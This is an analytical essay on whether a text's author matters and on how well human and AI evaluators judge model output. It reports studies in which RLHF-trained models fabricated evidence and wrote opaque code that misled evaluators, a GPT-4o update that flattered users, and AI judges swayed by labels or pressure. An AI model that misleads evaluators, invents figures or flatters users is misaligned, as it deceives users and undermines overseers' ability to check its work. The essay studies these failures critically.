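Someone reading a practical message usually wants to know something that the words can't settle, such as whether the sender is sorry or the reviewer has used the product. Call this *Q*, and keep Schnell's *X* for the finished text and *Z* for its history. The history is irrelevant to the reader only if

*P*(*Q* | *X*, *Z*) = *P*(*Q* | *X*)

Statisticians say that the text *X* screens off its history *Z* when learning *Z* doesn't change the probability of *Q* for a reader who already has *X*. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, denies that text screens off the thought behind it. Two people can produce identical words in different ways, and a reader has reason to treat the words differently. A person who makes a claim risks some reputation on it, can answer questions about it and may correct it later. Someone who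 pastes in a model's output may be unable to do any of this.

Authorship can be evidence of sincerity, knowledge and effort. On sincerity, *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces where models' statements about themselves come from. Models usually deny being conscious, but may affirm it when told to ignore their guidelines, and will describe a human lifestyle when asked for a diary. Šekrst concludes that these answers are not evidence of what they seem to report, because they depend on how the question is phrased and not on any state of the model. By the same reasoning, a model's "I am so sorry" is not evidence of remorse.

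On knowledge, *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training preserves the general patterns of how people report things more reliably than it preserves who said what. If so, readers would have trouble tracing a model's claim back to anyone who was in a position to know. As for effort, Zhu and Molnar's readers were surely right to infer that Alex had put less into a message written by a chatbot.

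How much a reader should conclude from a label depends on its wording. "AI wrote this" covers both a review based on nobody's experience and one that a model worded from a customer's notes. A reader who treats them as equally worthless is going beyond the evidence. But a reader who draws a sensible conclusion from an experimenter's false label hasn't reasoned badly. A drop in ratings therefore can't establish bias by itself. Researchers would have to show that the drop is larger than the evidence justifies, or that it affects qualities that authorship is no evidence of.

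### Texts that someone has to stand behind

People also use words to promise, apologise or vouch for a claim, and perhaps only a person who can answer for the words can do these things. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) starts from the philosopher Nick Smith's list of 12 features of the weightiest kind of apology, including accepting responsibility, being in a position to take the blame, and committing to do better. A chatbot that says sorry does little more than a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold. Even having the right beliefs about its mistake wouldn't be enough, because an apology is something a person does, not a report.

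Whether a machine can make a plain statement of fact is more disputed. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that it can't. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it, and that machines can't bear responsibility. Their example is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. We can learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, but the parrot hasn't committed itself to anything. In their view, a machine's output becomes a reason for belief only when a person vouches for it.

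*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) reaches the same conclusion by asking whether anyone can sanction the speaker for being wrong. It argues that models trained for correctness may produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, but that people still can't sanction the models. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) argues that people who inform one another show a kind of respect that the listener owes in return, and that we don't owe present-day models this respect.

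Almotahari also quotes the best argument on the other side, from Freiman and Miller. They ask why a computer's announcement over an airport loudspeaker isn't an assertion if the same announcement by an employee is one. Passengers learn the same thing from both. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find the arguments on both sides strong and call chatbots "proto-assertors".

People can learn from things that assert nothing, so most of this dispute can stay open here. Almotahari suggests that models may be like reliable clocks, and Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, links chatbots to scientific instruments. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person may vouch for a machine without understanding how it works, if people of sound judgement have watched it perform reliably over time. When a statement has no speaker, readers have good reason to ask who will take responsibility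 for it, but they can't conclude from this that it is false.

Magnus and colleagues use the idea of make-believe to explain how a chatbot's apologies differ from the information it gives. Pretending that a chatbot has told us something can direct our attention to a fact about the world, much as pretending that Orion is a hunter helps us find a star. But a pretend apology only adds to the fiction about the chatbot.

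A person can still use a machine to apologise. Butlin and Viebahn discuss proxy assertions, which a system produces on someone's behalf, and the idea seems to apply to apologies too. If one of Flanagan's students read the model's draft, meant it and sent it, the student apologised, even though Flanagan had less evidence of the student's sincerity than a clumsier email would have given her.

### Works of art as achievements

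In 1937 an authority on Dutch painting called *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer. After the war, Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. The writers Alfred Lessing and Arthur Koestler argued that the confession should not have changed anyone's judgement of the painting's beauty, because it changed nothing on the canvas. The bias argument about machine-written text rests on the same reasoning.

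Dutton replies in *Artistic Crimes* that we admire works of art partly as things people have done. He imagines a listener, dazzled by a pianist's speed, who learns that engineers sped up the recording. The sound is the same, but the listener was admiring the pianist's playing, and the pianist never played that fast. Dutton objects to forgery because it misrepresents an achievement. An openly labelled machine poem does not, and a reader who admires it less than a person's poem may be judging the achievement correctly.

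Dutton's view doesn't justify every penalty for machine-written text. He thinks the engineer's work may deserve admiration of its own, and he calls it philistine to reject a painting as worthless because it is a forgery. He would presumably say the same of a reader who dismissed a poem on learning that a model wrote it.

Kendall Walton's 1970 paper "Categories of Art" is the other standard source for the view that origins matter. In *Aesthetic Properties*, Walton restates its claim that a work's aesthetic properties depend on its historical context as well as on its other features. For example, a three-line poem may seem abrupt to a reader expecting a sonnet and complete to one expecting a haiku. But Walton's view supports marking down machine-written text less than Dutton's does, since a model's sonnet is presumably still a sonnet. Ransom adds in *Waltonian Perceptualism* that, on Walton's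 view, people can perceive a work in the right category without knowing its history.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine's poem can be creative. The usual argument that it can't is that creativity requires intention, since nobody would credit a person who knocked over some paint and happened to produce a beautiful picture. Thomson-Jones (2026) defends a version of this argument in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, claiming that generative AI only models agency. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue that calling something creative means crediting it with an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things. On their view, intention is one sign of that ability, and producing such things repeatedly is another. If they are right, a reader may ask whether a good machine poem was a fluke, but can't rule out creativity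 just because nobody intended the poem.

### Ratings of rhythm and clarity

These defences justify lower ratings for sincerity or achievement, but Porter and Machery's readers marked down supposed AI poems on almost every characteristic, and authorship is unlikely to bear on all of them. Haverals and Martin found that readers praised a feature under one label and criticised it under the other. If a label changes how a reader rates the rhythm of a line, the reader seems to have let a general dislike influence their judgement of something the author's identity can't affect.

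Some marking down of machine-written text may not be a mistake. Dutton borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey, in which an object we took for a carving turns out to be a natural product. We can still call it angular or jagged, but not witty or economical, because the last two words credit a maker. Words on a rating scale can be read either way, so "good rhythm" may describe how a line sounds or praise the poet's ear.

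Clarity may also depend partly on the reader. Almotahari relies on Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which we assume that a speaker is trying to be relevant and informative. A reader who makes that assumption will work at an obscure sentence until it makes sense, while one who thinks nobody meant anything by it may give up. The second reader sincerely finds the text less clear, though more effort might have made it clearer.

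Neither defence covers questions with a checkable answer. If the label changed how many stresses readers counted in a line, or whether they thought a sentence was grammatical, that would be an error under any theory. Ratings on a seven-point scale mix the defensible and indefensible parts of the penalty, so we can't tell from the existing experiments how much of it is a mistake.

### Five cases

The second premise is weakest for a condolence letter, which Wimsatt and Beardsley's exception for practical messages would cover. The letter matters to a mourner because a particular friend thought of her, and whether it is an achievement hardly matters. If a company's chatbot sent it unprompted, no friend has offered her condolences. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* stresses that commitments in speech are made by one person to another, and the company is no substitute for the friend.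 If the friend used a model and signed the result, the friend did send condolences, but the mourner has lost some evidence of care. She could still be wrong to think less of the friend, who may have spent an hour choosing among drafts for fear of saying something hurtful.

The words-only view is much stronger for poems. Wimsatt and Beardsley attribute a poem's thoughts to a dramatic speaker, so a poem about grief needn't be evidence that anyone grieved. But many readers want more than the words. Magma Poetry's *How human generated poetry can survive AI* describes the feeling of being understood by a poem's author, which a reader can't have if she believes there isn't one. That is a real loss, and a lower enjoyment score may accurately reflect it.

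How judges should treat AI work in a competition depends on what the prize is for. Rini (2024) argues in *The Artificial Sublime* that an AI image doesn't qualify for a photography prize that rewards skill with a camera, but might qualify for one that rewards aesthetic sensibility. Rini also describes a Sydney contest whose judges disqualified a picture as AI-generated when a local amateur had taken it. Dutton's principle can't help judges who are wrong about who did the work.

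People read a kettle review for information rather than as an achievement, so it matters whether the writer has used the kettle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this is true of 90% of human-written reviews and 30% of machine-written ones, and that half of all reviews are machine-written. A reader who doesn't know the source should put the chance at 60%. If she learns that a machine wrote the review, she should lower it to 30%, even though the text is the same. If she then learns that a customer supplied the facts and approved the draft, she should raise it most of the way back. But she has no reason to judge the review less well organised because a machine wrote it.

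Whether a mathematical proof is valid depends only on its steps, so the second premise is true of validity. A mathematician who has correctly followed every step doesn't need to know who wrote the proof, and marking it down for being machine-written would be a mistake. But most people who rely on a proof haven't checked it. They depend on someone to vouch for it, so the prover's track record is relevant to them. Mathematicians may also admire the person who found a proof, but that doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

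Suppose a report says that a factory's pressure valves passed inspection. As with the review, the words can't show that anyone tested the valves, but a safety report also needs a person to answer for it. An engineer who tested them, had a model write up the results and checked the draft can sign it in good conscience. If a machine did the testing too, a record of reliable performance might justify the signature. Sparrow and Flenady warn against institutions holding someone responsible for claims he had no means of verifying. A reader should trust such a report less, even if that person signed it.

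### Where to look for errors and whether there are any

A reviewer who knows that a model wrote the safety report can use that knowledge to decide what to check first. If models often invent references, she should start with the references. Until she has checked them, she can also reasonably treat the model's authorship as evidence that they may be wrong. Once she has found each one and confirmed that it supports the claim, she has no grounds for deducting marks because a model supplied it.

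Real checks miss things, so the source keeps some relevance. Suppose that 20% of machine-written reports and 5% of human-written ones contain a serious error, and that her check catches 80% of such errors and never raises a false alarm. After a clean check, the chance of a remaining error is

(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) ≈ 5%

for a machine-written report, and about 1% for a human-written one by the same calculation. The check has cut a gap of 15 percentage points to about four. A better check would cut it further, and a perfect one would remove it.

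A reviewer goes wrong if she lets the source of a text affect how she checks it. If she reads an ambiguous sentence as a mistake because a model wrote it, and then takes that mistake as further evidence that models are unreliable, she counts the same suspicion twice. Spending twice as long on machine-written reports as on human-written ones can also mislead her, because she will probably find more errors in them even when both contain equally many.

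## What follows for human evaluators who are not told the source

An evaluator who isn't told who wrote a text usually can't work it out, since most readers do little better than chance at recognising machine-written text. She therefore can't rely on the author's identity to decide where to look first. Someone could argue from this against human oversight, on the grounds that people who can't recognise a machine's writing can't be trusted to evaluate it.

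Finding an error takes different evidence from identifying an author. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten engineering and computer science students checked programs written by a language model and could run each program on their own test cases. Before the model's final round of training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test a student ran. Every program came from a model, so even a perfect ability to recognize machine-written code wouldn't have helped the students find the faulty ones.

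The argument needs a further claim about how evaluators go wrong. They may approve whatever looks right, which models can learn to exploit. They may not notice when their judgements are unreliable. Or some of the judgements recorded as theirs may have come from a machine. There is some evidence for each possibility.

### Training a model on people's approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of a model's outputs and train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. This makes the outputs more correct only to the extent that people approve of correct outputs and the reward model predicts their approval. If people tend to approve of confident answers, the language model can score higher by sounding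 more confident while being wrong just as often.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens. In their question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the passage, the two answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes for each program. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

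The researchers tried two reward models for question answering, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. They had too little human data on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. In a pilot, evaluators had written only two or three simple tests per program.

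| Task | Reward used in training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Question answering | Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but it made evaluators worse at judging them. In one setting, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Leniency alone can't explain this, because approval rose by 6 points while errors rose by almost 16. Evaluators must also have rejected more of the correct answers.

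After RLHF, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up figures on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test they wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators could easily find its mistake.

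Evaluators worked at least as hard on the programs written after RLHF, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But they had little chance of checking the question-answering task properly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

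### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code behind these results. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, so the language model usually couldn't find the right answer. When they used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, it classified 86 to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The code also gave the reward model no passage, so it couldn't have recognised the right answer. In reruns, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

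Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, question answering with the Chatbot Arena reward. Using the original code, they reproduced the original result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage as in the original setup but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or some other detail as well as on the missing text.

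No people judged the corrected model's answers in this rerun. Chandna and colleagues also didn't rerun the setting that produced the 58.5% figure, but the reward model in that setting never saw the passage either, so the same objection applies. The programming result may be more reliable, although the experiment's code truncated about a third of the problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

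Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a reasonable defence of using a reward model that never saw the passage, but a poor one for hiding most of the passage from the language model. Developers would normally let the language model read the text it has to answer questions about.

Evaluators did approve more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, and that finding still stands because they were judging real outputs under a realistic time limit. The study's faults cast doubt on how often ordinary training produces a model like this one, which had little to learn except how to persuade. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

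### An update that users liked

OpenAI met a related problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

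Among other changes in the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions when it decided to release the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

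The case doesn't isolate the effect of training on approval. OpenAI made several changes at once and could say only that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. Users also rate answers for different reasons from paid evaluators, who are usually told to look for errors. But ChatGPT users liked the flattery even though they knew a machine was answering them. The episode also partly supports human judgement, since the expert testers sensed something that didn't show up in the measurements.

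If a model can win approval without being right, overseers can't rely on the approval rate, their simplest measure of progress, because a rise may mean either that the model has improved or that it has become more convincing. Wen and colleagues could tell the difference only because they had reliable answers, from people who had read the passages without a time limit and from an average of 34 tests per programming problem. When they used those answers as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. Overseers of other work can do something similar by mixing in tasks whose answers they already know, though this is hard for work that nobody can yet check.

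### Whether evaluators notice when a judgement isn't theirs

A developer might ask evaluators to explain their choices, hoping to expose careless or mistaken ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how informative such explanations are, using a trick that psychologists first used with photographs of faces. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. After half of these choices, they were shown one response on a new page and asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

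People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The study doesn't show that 91% of judgements are wrong, because the computer had already recorded each person's real choice and an ordinary feedback system doesn't swap choices afterwards. Participants saw one response on its own, and some may have forgotten which one they had picked. Others may have noticed the swap without mentioning it, and Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person said outright that the response wasn't their choice. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, counting those who mentioned them in the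 final questionnaire.

Many of the pairs were probably also close calls. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When two responses are about equally good, people can easily find reasons to prefer either one.

The study shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a considered choice. People wrote just as much about the swapped responses as about their real choices, and took about as long, so an auditor couldn't have used length or writing time to tell the two apart. Showing evaluators the same pair again later, in the opposite order, would better test whether they hold a stable view.

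Wu also examined what happens when wrong judgements go into training unnoticed. A reward model gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*) to a response *y* to a prompt *x*. For each pair of responses, training reduces the quantity

−log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

where *y*₁ is the response the evaluator preferred, *y*₂ is the other one, and *σ* converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. A large difference means that the reward model is confident about which response people prefer. Wu trained two reward models on 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset after swapping some of the labels at random.

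With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. The average difference in scores shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

Suppose 80% of evaluators prefer response A to response B, and someone swaps 30% of the labels at random. A is now the recorded winner in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, of the judgements. A reward model trained on these judgements will still rank A first, but with much less confidence. Random mistakes therefore do less damage than the halved signal suggests.

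Evaluators' real mistakes are unlikely to be random, though, because evaluators are probably least reliable on the pairs that are hardest to separate. When Wu swapped only the hardest 30% of pairs, the signal almost disappeared, while swapping the clearest 30% left most of it intact. A developer who tracks only the reward model's overall accuracy could miss this problem.

AI judges aren't an obvious replacement for human evaluators. Wu told 13 language models that the response they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched to that response 91.4% of the time.

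### Crowd workers who copy a model's answers

Recognising machine authorship matters when the evaluator's judgement may itself have come from a machine. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarising task. Detectors that examine wording can be tried on summaries, but not on multiple-choice answers copied from a model.

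Zhang and colleagues look for copying in the pattern of agreement between workers. Suppose that workers have to label online comments as toxic or harmless. The person who commissioned the work first gets a language model to label the same comments, then takes only those that the model called toxic. Two workers who actually read them will agree more often about the same comment than about two different comments, because they are reacting to the same words. A worker who copies the model calls all of them toxic, so she agrees with a colleague equally often in both cases. For a yes-or-no task like this one, a worker's score among comments with the same model label is roughly

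*P*(agreement on the same comment) − *P*(agreement on different comments)

The method repeats this for the comments the model labeled harmless and combines the results. A worker who only copies gets a score near zero, even though nobody knows the correct labels.

This method works only if enough other workers read the comments and the commissioner's model resembles the one the cheats use. It can catch people who copy some or all of their answers, but it may miss someone who forms her own view and then blends it with the model's. Zhang and colleagues tested it by adding simulated cheats to real data, and real cheats may behave differently.

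A developer who doesn't notice workers copying their judgments may think people approve of a model's behaviour when the approval came from another model, or even from the same one. Adding workers won't help if the new ones copy too.

### Evaluators who see the model's suggestion first

A model can shape evaluators' judgements even when they don't cheat. Many projects show people a model's answer and ask them to approve or correct it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara studied how this affects the answers of 410 annotators. In the main experiment, they labelled 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could choose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for someone's reasons to get vaccinated. Some annotators worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

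Five annotators labelled each excerpt, and the researchers kept any label that at least three annotators chose. These majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when annotators didn't see its suggestions, and 81 to 87% when they did, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made annotators more confident in their answers.

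The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. It scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unnecessary labels. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from the change in people's labels.

Some of those changes may have been improvements, since someone working through 20 possible labels can overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may remind her of it. The experiment can't show how often this happened, because these labels have no independently correct answer. But the effect was large enough to change a study's conclusions. Unaided people found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, while people who saw suggestions found 19.

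A person who approves a model's answers after seeing them is therefore a weak check on that model, at least when several answers are plausible. Developers who want an independent check can have evaluators record their own answer before they see the model's suggestion. Answering first takes no longer than working unaided, and suggestions didn't make people any faster in this experiment.

### Peer reviews written by models

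Experts also delegate their judgements to AI. Researchers review and score the papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Most of these papers are largely human-written, but the reviewers do a job similar to an evaluator's and have more expertise than most crowd workers. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that a detector classed 15,899 of the reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-generated. Emi's company sells the detector, but when he ran it on the conference's 2022 reviews as a check, it classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

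ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content. Emi argues that many reviewers let the models judge the papers as well as write the reviews. If the models had only put reviewers' own opinions into words, AI-written reviews should have had the same average score as other reviews, but scores rose with the amount of AI involvement.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared about 9,000 pairs of reviews, each with one human-written and one AI-generated review of the same paper. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, slightly higher than the human average of 4.13. The paper's abstract describes the difference as "a full point higher", which doesn't match these results. Differences in paper quality can't explain the higher scores, since both reviews in each pair were of the same paper,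 but reviewers who delegate their writing may be more lenient anyway.

Without human guidance, models seem to score papers far more generously. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers assess 60 ICLR papers. The AI reviewers' average scores were 7.3 and 6.1, depending on the model, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. If ICLR's reviewers had pasted in a model's score, the gap would probably have been much wider than 0.3 points. Many may have chosen the score themselves and had the model write the justification, or told the model to be strict.

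The content of the reviews differed more clearly. Abdulhai and colleagues found that human reviewers commented more on a paper's clarity and relevance, while AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to mention reproducibility. Some mistakes suggest that nobody checked the model's work. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a reviewer who complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because a model failed to read the figures. It also notes that earlier analyses found AI-generated reviews harsher than human ones, so the direction of the bias may depend on the model and the prompt.

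Baumann and colleagues found that human scores predicted the conference's decisions better than AI-generated scores did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI-generated score. This isn't good evidence that the human reviewers judged the papers better, because the area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions, had read the reviews first. ICLR had also told the chairs which reviews two detectors had flagged, so the chairs may have given the flagged reviews less weight.

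A stronger reason for concern is that AI reviewers tend to agree with one another and, like people, can be swayed by presentation. In Baumann's study, AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human reviews were. When the researchers had a model rewrite papers to please the AI reviewers, without improving the science, scores rose by 0.45 points on average.

A conference asks for several reviews in the hope that one reviewer will catch what another misses. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they work independently, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. If they all rely on the same model and it gives them the same review, all three will miss it 30% of the time. An area chair who sees three favourable reviews may not know whether they were independent.

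ICLR asked its area chairs to treat a detector's flag as one sign of a poor review and not to penalise reviewers whose judgements were sound. This policy treats authorship and quality as separate questions, but applying it takes a lot of work. Emi reports the economist Alex Imas's point that judging whether an AI-generated review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper oneself.

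## Whether evaluators should be told who wrote the text

Organisations that ask people or AI judges to evaluate text usually know who wrote it, and have to decide whether to tell the evaluators. Knowing the source can help evaluators decide where to look for errors, but it can also change their opinion of things that have nothing to do with the author. Two experiments measured that change, one in judgements of style and the other in judgements of logic.

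### One bus story under true and false labels

Haverals and Martin compared Queneau with GPT-4 using 30 of Queneau's versions of a story about a bus passenger, including a sonnet, a dream and one in Cockney. GPT-4 rewrote the book's plainest version in each of the same styles. The 556 human participants judged five pairs each, and 13 AI judges did the same task. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage.

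| Who judged | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Attribution bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people modestly favored GPT-4. With true labels, they chose it 47.8% of the time, which is too close to half to distinguish from a tie. A publisher who tested the passages only with true labels would conclude that GPT-4 was no better than Queneau at matching a style, whereas a blind test would suggest it was slightly better. The publisher needs the blind result, because the question was only which passage fitted the style.

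The two labelled results average (47.8 + 61.5) / 2, or 54.7%, which is close to the blind result of 55.3%. This is what we would expect if a human label adds *d* points to whichever passage carries it. If readers choose GPT-4's passage *b* per cent of the time when blind, true labels give *b* − *d*, swapped labels give *b* + *d*, and the average is *b*. The average is less close to the blind result for the AI judges, whose labelled results average 47.0%, and it can be far off for a single pair. AI judges chose GPT-4's science-fiction version 79% of the time when blind, but their labelled results averaged only 65%.

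The effect of the labels is better supported than GPT-4's lead, which rests on 30 pairs of passages and a significance test that treats one person's five choices as if five people had made them. But the human label named Queneau and his translator, so some of the 13.7 points may reflect respect for a named author, even though two in three participants had never heard of the book. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the experiment with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they used only AI judges in that version.

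One of the 30 styles, the lipogram, can be checked objectively because it must leave out a chosen letter, in this case "e". Queneau's translator never used the letter, while GPT-4 used it nine times. AI judges still chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with true labels and 23 of 36 with swapped labels. GPT-4o Mini praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose GPT-4's version less often when it was labelled as human-written (6 of 33, compared with 12 of 31), though with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

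Only the AI judges had to explain their choices. They praised the heavy phonetic spelling in Queneau's Cockney version as a commitment to the accent when the labels were true, but called it "caricatured" and "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were swapped. An auditor who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable. In a larger experiment, 14 models both wrote passages and judged them, and swapping the labels reversed a judge's choice in 32.5% of cases.

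### Flawed arguments with a human label

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each person saw either the same author label on every comment or no label. At the end, everyone rated how much they trusted the commenter.

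| Label on every comment | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

The labels made little difference to ratings of the sound comments, which averaged 3.84. People therefore rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones when they saw no label, but only about half a point higher when they saw the human label.

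The human label made people less careful, but the AI label did not make them more careful than no label did. People who saw no label were at least as hard on the fallacies as those who saw the AI label. People who saw either of the labels that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, or roughly six seconds per comment. Haverals and Martin's readers were also faster with labels, taking about 90 seconds to decide compared with 116 without them.

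The people who saw no label probably assumed that other people had written the comments, as Zhu and Molnar's readers seem to have assumed about Alex's emails. If so, believing in a human author doesn't by itself make readers careless. The explicit human label may have worked as an endorsement. With Alex's emails, by contrast, the human label changed almost nothing, while the AI label hurt readers' impressions of Alex. Those readers were judging a person's sincerity rather than an argument, so there is no general rule about which label has an effect.

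An accurate label can make evaluators less careful. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but evaluators who saw the label "human with AI assistance" were among the worst at noticing fallacies. They took the label to mean that a person had supplied the ideas and AI had polished them.

The effect may be a different size in ordinary work. Participants knew the study was about errors in reasoning, and half the comments contained one, so the unlabelled group may have been unusually alert. The label also appeared 32 times in a row.

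Eye-tracking offers some support for the idea that people read text less closely when it is labelled as human-written. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 40 people without medical training read answers to health questions. Participants looked more at the text of answers labelled as AI, and more at the label itself when the answer was labelled as human. They also trusted the same answers slightly more with the human label, by 0.13 points out of 5. The experiment had no unlabelled group, so it can't show which label changed how people read.

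### Why labels swayed AI judges in one study and not the other

Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels did not clearly change how these AI judges rated the logic of either kind of comment. In the Queneau experiment, however, labels swayed AI judges two and a half times as much as they swayed human judges.

The choice of models doesn't explain this. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both experiments, and every model in the Queneau experiment was more biased than the average person. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were steady when judging fallacies, but they were also among the eight models Sun and colleagues tested, all of which rated health answers as more trustworthy when the answers were labeled as human.

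How much the label sways a judge probably depends on the question the judge is asked. A judge can find a fallacy by following the argument, but nothing in a passage settles whether its Cockney is convincing, and trust depends partly on the source. Whether a text is a lipogram, meaning that it avoids a particular letter, can also be checked, yet the label still swayed AI judges, possibly because language models of that time were poor at counting letters. A checkable answer may therefore protect a judge only if the judge is able to check it.

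The format probably matters as well. Haverals and Martin had judges choose between two passages with opposite labels, while Nahar's judges scored one comment at a time. If a judge finds two passages about equally good, a slight preference for the human label is enough to decide the choice, but the same preference might move a score by only a tenth of a point. None of these studies varied the question and the format separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

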